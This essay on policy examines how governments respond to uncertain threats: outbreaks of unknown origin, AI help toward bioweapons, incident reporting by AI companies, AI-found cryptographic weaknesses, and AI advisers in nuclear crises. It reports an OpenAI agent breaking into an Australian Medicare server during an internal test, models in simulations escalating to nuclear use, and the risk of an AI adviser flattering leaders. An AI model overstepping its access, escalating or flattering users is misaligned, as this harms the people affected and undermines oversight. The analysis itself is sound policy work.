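### Natural, accidental or deliberate

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. Some American scientists found this plausible, while American intelligence suspected a leak. Outside scientists could not map where the victims had been until 1992. Their map showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

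Governments have made other mistakes about the source of an outbreak. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health officials at first blamed restaurant workers' poor hygiene, and learned of the attack a year later, when the commune's leader accused his former aides. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, some officials looked for a link to Iraq, but the FBI eventually traced the spores to a US Army laboratory. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed. In January 2025 the CIA leaned towards a laboratory accident, but with low confidence.

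In the first week of an outbreak, a government has to decide how to contain the disease and whether to retaliate against a suspected attacker. The second decision requires much stronger evidence. The government can start isolating patients, testing and treating at once, because these measures are much the same whatever the source and a false alarm does little harm. Retaliating against the wrong country might start a war. Retaliation can also wait, because a state can punish a biological attack months later, whereas a state facing a nuclear strike might lose its silo-based missiles within half an hour.

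The investigation has to start quickly because early samples disappear, memories fade, and the government needs to know whether an attacker is about to release more of the pathogen. But the country where the outbreak began controls most of the evidence, and an early accusation gives it a reason to keep investigators out. If admitting an accident would bring the same punishment as an attack, its officials will probably conceal the accident, as Soviet officials did after the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk.

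In the Dark Winter exercise, held near Washington in June 2001, former officials played a National Security Council facing smallpox in three states. They didn't know who had released the virus, and they had 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. After two simulated weeks there were about 16,000 cases in 25 states, and the vaccine was running out. The organisers had assumed that each patient would infect about ten others, which some epidemiologists thought far too many. Still, better decisions by the players could hardly have solved the shortage. The United States later bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American.

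The Nuclear Threat Initiative ran another exercise with the Munich Security Conference in 2021. An unusual strain of monkeypox spread from a fictional country, and the players learned only later that terrorists had released an engineered virus. The scenario's death toll reached 270 million. Countries that acted early did much better, but the organisers had scripted that result, so it isn't evidence that early action works. The more useful finding was that no institution was clearly responsible for investigating an outbreak of unknown origin. The World Health Organization investigates natural outbreaks, and the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged attacks. The organisers proposed a new team under the Secretary-General to fill the gap between them.

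### Whether AI gives more people access to biological weapons

Until recently, making a biological weapon took skills that few people had. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to kill people with germs and toxins failed. The worry is that AI could give many more people some of the missing expertise.

In a study published in February 2026, researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on most of the tests that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had no AI. About nine in ten of those using AI said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

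The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, where 153 novices attempted a series of basic virology tasks over several weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6, so the trial can't rule out either no benefit or a large one.

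Together, the studies suggest that AI gave novices a great deal of knowledge but much less practical skill. This is some reassurance about novices, but it is little evidence about people who have laboratory training and lack only the knowledge.

The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones were on sale by the time its results were published about half a year later. A government that waits for a trial to show a clear danger will learn only how dangerous models were at least half a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI both added stricter biological safeguards to new models in 2025 without waiting for such evidence, because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice. If such a precaution proves unnecessary, the main harm is that some legitimate researchers will have had harmless questions refused.

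## State decisions on fast-moving AI risks

A minister who spends a year studying AI models will then face different models, whereas a new virus is usually much the same after a month of study. A few companies hold most of the information about the models, and experts who have read the same evidence disagree about whether the worst case is a wave of computer crime or the end of humanity.

### The pace of AI and the pace of government

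METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks are in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The best public models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

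Laws and standards often take longer than a year. NIST, which sets US civilian encryption standards, finished its first standards for resisting attacks by quantum computers in 2024, about eight years after it began, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*. Illinois passed a law on AI audits in July 2026, with the first audits due in 2028. If METR's trend held, the time horizon would grow about thirtyfold between the law's passage and the first audits. Australia's financial regulator reviewed how banks handle AI in late 2025. By the time it threatened to punish poor controls in April 2026, the industry was worrying about Mythos, a new Anthropic model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026).

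A law that is slow to pass can still work if it doesn't depend on what models can do. A duty to report break-ins within three days makes as much sense for next year's models as for this year's, but a list of dangerous skills may be out of date before it takes effect. Tests also go out of date, and replacing them is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost a million dollars.

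Some critics think METR's figures mislead governments. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic, because a computer can score them all and mistakes rarely matter, and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a system that fails half the time isn't reliable. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records from inside AI companies show much weaker performance on real work.

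Those records support the critics on how capable AI is, but less clearly on how fast it is improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Those tasks are far shorter than the 27 hours METR gives for a similar success rate. But in March the agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. So the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80% success rate, and that higher rate matters more for work that nobody checks.

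### What companies know and what experts dispute

Governments can read such figures only because companies chose to publish them. The leading companies also use stronger models internally than they sell. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes METR's recent investigation of how much Anthropic's own AI speeds up its research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up. But Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks, so officials who read the public version can't check the reasoning. OpenAI has called for a law that would make companies track and publish signs that AI is accelerating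 AI research.

More data wouldn't settle the dispute about the worst case. Mowshowitz thinks that if AI starts improving itself this quickly, it will probably kill everyone. Marcus sees no evidence that Mythos is an important step towards broad superintelligence.

Such disagreement matters less for cheap measures than for expensive ones. Suppose a reporting rule costs companies $10 million a year, and the feared catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The rule is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 0.01 percentage points. If that chance is 2%, the rule must prevent one such catastrophe in 200. If it is 0.1%, the rule must prevent one in ten. People who hold these two estimates may still disagree about the rule, but both can see what evidence would help. A trillion-dollar pause in AI development could be justified only by a much larger catastrophe, and they disagree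 about whether one is possible.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and that it had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions, read parts of some internal files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

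The Australian government didn't notice the breach. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August during a review of past agent activity, according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026). On 10 September it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked that inbox once a day, and its staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email.

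OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 30 to report it, and the government took nine days to tell the people who would have to respond. At METR's rate, time horizons would have grown by about 70% during OpenAI's 84 days.

OpenAI told the government that it had spent the month after its discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese that the company's procedures had fallen short, Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports. OpenAI's published policy puts incidents that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". Delaying publication is reasonable because attackers could learn about a flaw from a public notice before anyone has fixed it, but this doesn't justify delaying a private call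 to the owner of the website.

Australia had specialists at its AI Safety Institute, whose job is to monitor, test and share information on AI's capabilities and harms, according to the Australian government's *Keep Australians safe*. But the institute couldn't help because nobody had sent it the report. In Jost's terms, the information existed inside the government but hadn't reached the people who needed it. The delay did little harm this time because the files were mostly mundane. If the agent had taken patients' records or left a way back in, the report would have gone to the same inbox and could have been delayed too.

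### Seventeen days to assess an attack on encryption

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it because researchers expect these problems to be hard even for quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found a quantum method that solves some of these problems much faster than any previously known method as one part of the system grows.

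At the sizes people use, the new method is much slower than older attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's (CIRG) *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. CIRG is a panel of 21 academic and industry researchers who serve in a personal capacity, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). It published its assessment on the same day as Anthropic's papers and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the standards and urged organisations to move faster.

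The response was quick, but not as quick as it looks, because Anthropic had given the results to several members of the panel on 16 November, two weeks before publication. NIST took a public position 17 days after that first disclosure. The US government had also seen drafts.

Everyone involved already had practice with this kind of disclosure. In June Anthropic had privately told the designers of HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering, that it had found an attack on it. Anthropic announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list when it published the result, according to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Checking an attack can take longer than finding it, even in a field with many experts. In the same project, Claude took about a week to develop an attack on a weakened version of a cipher, and two researchers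 needed nearly a month to be confident that it worked, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

### Why the second response was faster

Cryptographers had three advantages over Services Australia. First, they knew who should receive the results, because everyone in the field knows which body owns a standard and which researchers understand it. Second, they could check the claims without access to Anthropic's computers or staff, because a proof is the same for every reader. Third, the government already had a policy, since President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the move to new encryption and federal agencies had deadlines for it. NIST could therefore respond by confirming a plan, which is much quicker than making one. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond*, notes that cryptographers design their systems on the assumption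 that any algorithm may eventually fail.

Most AI risks have none of these advantages. No one can prove whether a model would deceive its owners, outsiders can't examine the model without the company's help, and officials may not have agreed beforehand on which findings would justify which responses.

The companies also had different incentives, since Anthropic was announcing a discovery that brought it credit, whereas OpenAI had to admit that its agent had broken into a government website. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that both companies had privately told the government about other cryptographic findings that autumn. This suggests that the difference depended more on the kind of news than on the company, and that legal duties to report matter most when the news is embarrassing.

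Those private findings are also a reason not to treat the cryptography case as a complete success. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the three bodies saw no immediate, widespread threat but didn't name the affected systems. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's confident statement seems to cover only the published papers. Outsiders had to guess about the unpublished findings, and one prominent engineer inferred from the NSA's advice that ordinary computers might threaten widely used elliptic-curve encryption.

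Secrecy may be right here, because details would help attackers until organisations have replaced the weak systems. But it means that only a small group can check the most important judgement, that there is no immediate threat. Even Congress lacked information, and two members asked for a classified briefing only hours before Anthropic published its papers, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

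### Duties in force and promises

California, New York and Illinois have begun to require by law some of the information that governments lack (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026, on California and New York; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026, on Illinois). The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the accord's first deadlines.

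| Measure | What large AI developers must do or have promised | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
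| Illinois, SB 315 | Have an independent audit every year | Law, takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary promise, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |

Only California's reporting duty was in force when OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach. Counting from 11 August, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 26 August and a 72-hour deadline on 14 August. OpenAI sent its email on 10 September. But the breach probably didn't count under California's law, which covers incidents such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Even if the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had to tell California's emergency services office, and Australia would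 have depended on that office to pass on the news.

Both deadlines also start too late to affect the longest delay, the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach, and a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. Outside audits could help, because an auditor can ask how soon a company reviews what its agents have done. How much they help will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and publish, as Anthropic's removals from METR's report illustrate. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may also prefer a lenient one. The accord's first test will come at the end of December, the deadline for hiring auditors.

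Government institutes can learn some things without waiting for a company's report. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, employ specialists who test models. OpenAI says that in 2025 the American centre found two flaws that together could have let an attacker take control of computers its ChatGPT agent was using, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Services Australia lacked this kind of expertise on the day the email arrived. But companies have mostly given these institutes access by agreement, so a company could refuse a test that might embarrass it.

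Skilled staff are also easy to lose. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the agency would have made much better progress on a backlog if it had not recently lost people.

### Exercises on AI emergencies

Officials have rehearsed for emergencies like these. The American cybersecurity agency CISA ran an exercise in Virginia in June 2024 with more than 50 experts from governments and companies. It ran a larger one in San Francisco that September, about an AI incident at a financial firm. The participants helped CISA write a voluntary guide, published in January 2025, on what companies should tell the government and one another after an AI incident.

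RAND has run exercises on worse cases, including one in which players took the roles of senior American national security officials after damaging cyberattacks. They didn't know whether a hostile state, criminals or an AI system outside anyone's control was responsible, and their options depended heavily on the answer. They could threaten to retaliate against a state, but that would not deter a runaway AI system, and they might need help from a rival such as China to stop it.

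As in an outbreak of unknown origin, officials can begin some measures before they know the source, such as disconnecting damaged systems and protecting hospitals and power plants. They can do this much faster if they have already decided who may order a data centre to shut down. The players' difficulty was partly built into the scenario, so it doesn't show how real officials would perform. But the Medicare breach suggests that a real government may first struggle with simpler tasks, such as getting the report to the right office.

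### Too little or too much

Some critics think Australia has done too little. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*, note that the government abandoned its plan for an advisory body of AI experts. When Albanese then announced an AI office in his own department in July, the opposition complained that it would only add bureaucracy, according to FBC News' *Just more bureaucracy* (2026). The breach had already happened by then, although neither side knew it. The office would have helped if it had given companies one number to call, but it would have added another step if the email had still gone to the public inbox.

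The cryptography results drew the opposite complaint. For several days before publication, people speculated that AI had broken the encryption that protects banks and cryptocurrencies. One cryptocurrency executive called the results a "nothingburger", and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). This was mostly a failure of communication. The official advice was to speed up an existing plan.

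Speeding up the change of encryption and keeping to the current pace both carry risks. Soghoian worries that a rushed change will cost much more than a planned one and take important systems offline. But spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a way to break them. To keep messages safe, the old encryption must stay unbroken until the sender replaces it, and then for as long as the last messages sent with it must stay secret. Federal agencies must make the first large part of the change, for their most important systems, by the end of 2030. If an agency waits until then, a message it sends just before the deadline that must stay secret for 20 years is safe only if nobody can break the old encryption before 2050, which few cryptographers would now promise.

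That makes moving quickly worthwhile for long-lived secrets, but much less so for a system whose messages are worthless within a week. NIST's advice to start with the most critical systems is consistent with this. NIST has also promised an earlier date for retiring the old standards but hasn't named one, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

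I think governments are clearly doing too little to get information about AI risks. Requiring companies to report serious incidents promptly to the government whose systems the incidents affect would be a small burden even if the worst fears about AI are wrong. It is less clear that governments are doing too little to slow AI development, because the case for slowing it depends on the worst case, which is disputed. CIRG's advice to build systems whose encryption can be replaced quickly addresses some of this uncertainty, since an agency that can change its encryption in a month loses less if it chooses the wrong standard or date.

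## AI systems as advisers in security decisions

Governments have begun to take advice from AI while they are still learning to assess it. AI can help at almost every stage of a security decision. It can find a missile launcher in thousands of satellite images, summarise intercepted messages, estimate the chance that a rival will attack, draft a list of responses, and play the rival in a war game. A person may still make the decision, but from facts and options that the AI has selected. That selection can influence the decision, since people in the experiment by Slovic and colleagues were more willing to use a nuclear weapon if they had first seen a larger strike.

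Little is publicly known about how armed forces use AI. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, say in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon has used AI in recent operations, most notably for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Nuclear operations are a lower priority, though work continues on tasks such as protecting nuclear communications from hackers. According to Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, major powers already use AI in war games, but it is uncertain how far they use it in actual military decisions.

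Faster analysis would have settled only part of the argument for attacking Iran in February. AI that analyzes satellite images quickly can help show whether someone is rebuilding an enrichment plant, but it can't find uranium in a tunnel that no sensor has seen into.

### AI forecasts and the best human forecasters

The best evidence that AI could improve decisions comes from forecasting. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI models and people about events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't have learned the answers in training. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Being about 14 percentage points off the right probability on every question would add the same 0.02 to a forecaster's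 score (0.14² ≈ 0.02).

The best models had by then overtaken the general public. At the rate they were improving, the institute expected them to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5, so the best may already match the best human forecasters on such questions. But many of the questions are about whether a published figure, such as a share price, will rise, whereas a cabinet is more likely to ask how a particular leader would react to a blockade.

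AI forecasts also cost little to produce. A ministry could ask for numerical forecasts on a thousand questions every morning and score them against what happened, which intelligence agencies have rarely done with their own reports. The scores would soon show whether the system was well calibrated on routine events, though not on something as rare as a nuclear attack.

People can also forecast better with AI's help. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six forecasting questions. Those who could consult a strong model were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that offered no forecasts. Even an assistant told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen helped, perhaps because a flawed second opinion still makes people reconsider.

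### The case for building decision tools

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the case for such tools in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that the progress that makes AI dangerous also makes protective tools possible, and that it matters which comes first. When AI is improving quickly, having a good tool six months earlier could mean having it before a crisis instead of after. They suggest preparing data, building software around existing models, and paying for computing power. 80,000 Hours makes a similar case in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025) and discusses objections, including that companies might build the tools anyway and that the work could speed up dangerous AI.

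The first objection is strong for general forecasting, since traders will pay for accurate predictions. Companies have less reason to test a tool on old classified reports or to persuade a ministry to record its mistakes. Outside effort would probably do more good on these tasks.

Forethought also hopes for tools that help rivals negotiate and verify agreements. These might ease commitment problems, which better judgement alone can't solve. For example, an AI inspector could examine a state's secret records, report only whether the state had kept to an agreed limit, and then delete what it had seen. That would partly answer Iran's worry that inspections help an attacker choose targets. Both sides would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

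### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Skill at forecasting doesn't guarantee good advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each leader assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side responsible learned that this was an accident.

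In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, and accidents twice escalated an extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. When one side used tactical nuclear weapons or went further, the other side de-escalated only 18% of the time.

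Deadlines changed the models' behavior, especially GPT-5.2's. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. It had described its choice as "controlled" and "strictly limited". Its opponent, Gemini, had noticed the gap between GPT-5.2's threats and its actions, and expected a conventional attack.

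The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, such as a feared first strike, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The game's rules may also explain some of the violence, because every game had a winner and a model trying to win has little reason to concede.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, in which models gave advice instead of playing. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Half were about escalation in a crisis, and the rest were about arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt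 five times, for about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, the models could do nothing, threaten force or use it, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. Nuclear threats or use made up 8% of answers from ERNIE and 23% from GLM, both Chinese models, with the other six in between. Nearly all of these were threats, since every model chose actual nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Which country the models advised affected their answers more than the added pressure did. They chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, so it isn't necessarily a bias.

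All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A rate this low can occur even when a model is fairly consistent, since one that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it all five times on only 44% of prompts (0.85^5 ≈ 0.44). A more worrying result is that on 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader would have to ask more than once to discover this disagreement, and even consistent answers are not necessarily good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

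Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against treating the benchmark's results as a ranking of which models are best suited to give nuclear advice. The scenarios have no correct answers, and the researchers didn't collect answers from human experts for comparison. Officials might also give different answers if asked the same question five times.

### How much depends on the test

Researchers have found signs of escalation since early in these models' development. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider and colleagues, 2024) reported that all five models tested sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. But *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reported a different result when AI players could set their own aims and describe their moves freely. Two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided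 war, and did so again after one of them got new tactical weapons. The AI players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't say which difference from Payne's game mattered.

Another test removed almost every reason for restraint. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival without risk of retaliation. The models were told that their leaders expected to win, and the prompt didn't mention civilians. Most models usually advised a launch, but the language they reasoned in could make a large difference. Even though its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a launch 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% of the time when told to reason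 in Japanese about the same English prompt.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these tests, and its behaviour varied widely.

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons or advised their use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Crisis with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | Defenceless rival, certain victory | 93–100% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | Varied crises, no stated winner | Under 2% of answers |

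These rates are only roughly comparable, because a game has many turns and therefore many chances to use a weapon. Still, one test is not enough to call GPT-5.2 either hawkish or cautious.

### What the tests can't show about a real leader

None of these tests included a leader who could question the advice, reject it or ask a general for another view. The benchmark also left out some of the most useful things an adviser can suggest, such as consulting an ally, sending a private message or gathering more information. In 1962 Mao's government learned what it needed by asking the Americans in Warsaw, but the benchmark had no option for recommending this. Jensen and colleagues let models reject the options for a sample of prompts. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and each time proposed cooperation with conditions.

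Models may also treat a game differently from a real request. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A refusal would be safer than advice to launch, but an armed force might buy a version that refuses less often. The armed force would probably also give the model secret documents and instructions of its own, which could change the advice.

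None of these tests covers the companies' latest models, though Touchent's study included some that were newer than Payne's. More capable models might give better advice, but they can still pursue the wrong aim. An armed force that wants to know how its own system behaves will have to test it, and retest it after every update.

An AI adviser might appeal to leaders who distrust their officials, because it can't stage a coup or run against them in an election. It might also give them facts they would otherwise never hear. But it would still depend on reports from government agencies. If it had learned to please its user, it could also repeat the leader's beliefs in more convincing words, much as Mao's isolated officials did.

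### Automation bias

People who take advice from a machine may accept it too readily, a tendency called automation bias. They may act on a wrong instruction, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students watched the gauges in a simulated cockpit, and some also had a computer that signalled when to act. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer might be wrong. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the problems it failed to report, while those with only the gauges noticed 97% of the same problems. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, the students who had it followed the instruction about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

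Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

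Misplaced trust in software has killed people in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one that the system had mistaken for missiles, killing three airmen. A Pentagon review found that the crews had been trained to trust the software.

Officials can also give AI advice too little weight. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that national security professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, and forecast less accurately as a result. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries were asked to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those with slightly more tended to rely on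 it too much. This bias levelled off among people who knew AI well. A short introductory course could therefore make officials more confident in AI without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

A more reliable AI adviser may improve decisions less than its error rate suggests, because users may check its answers less carefully. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 80% of the errors. Then 2% of its answers mislead them. If a better system is wrong only 2% of the time, but its users catch just 20% of the errors, 1.6% of its answers mislead them. The better system makes a fifth as many errors but misleads its users almost as often.

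Adding a second person to check a machine's advice may not help much. Skitka and colleagues found in experiments that two-person crews made about as many errors from relying too much on automation as individuals did, but that people made fewer when they were accountable for their accuracy. An agency could also have analysts write down their own estimates before they see the machine's. This would show how often they revise their estimates afterward, and whether the revisions are improvements.

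### Promises of human control

Automation bias limits what a promise to keep humans in charge can achieve. The United States, Britain and France made such a promise about nuclear weapons in 2022. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have now said something similar. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* reports that India repeated its position at the United Nations in October 2026.

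Presidents Trump and Xi may have gone further in November. After they met in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a machine's list would meet the requirement to take part while having little control over the decisions.

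Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). None of the declaration's four points, as listed in HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China*, concerns AI. In early December, members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

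These promises are still useful because they rule out handing the launch decision to a machine, which a state might otherwise do to make its threats more believable. But a president who launches because an AI system wrongly reported an attack has kept the promise. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* therefore proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and assess the whole system against it, as regulators do with civilian nuclear reactors. Engineers could measure parts of this risk, such as how often the AI system mistakes a research rocket for a missile, but they could hardly measure how often a frightened president would believe the false alarm.

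### Early warning and the time to decide

AI could make nuclear warning safer by quickly spotting contradictions, such as the one in November 1979, when warning displays showed an attack that radars did not detect. But no nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so engineers would have to train the system largely on test launches and simulations. It might then misinterpret something missing from that data, as Soviet warning satellites did in 1983 when they mistook sunlight for missile launches.

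AI could also weaken the cross-checks between satellites and radars if the same system interpreted the data from both. A single error could then produce two alarms, so the second would be much weaker evidence of an attack. A fail-safe review could look for such errors, but keeping separate software for each sensor would be simpler.

Faster analysis can add only a little to the seven minutes a president has to decide whether to launch, because AI can't delay the incoming warheads. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former American officials discuss the longer-term danger that AI might make missile submarines easy enough to find that they become vulnerable to attack. If a country could no longer count on its submarines surviving, it would have a stronger reason to launch its land-based missiles on warning of an attack.

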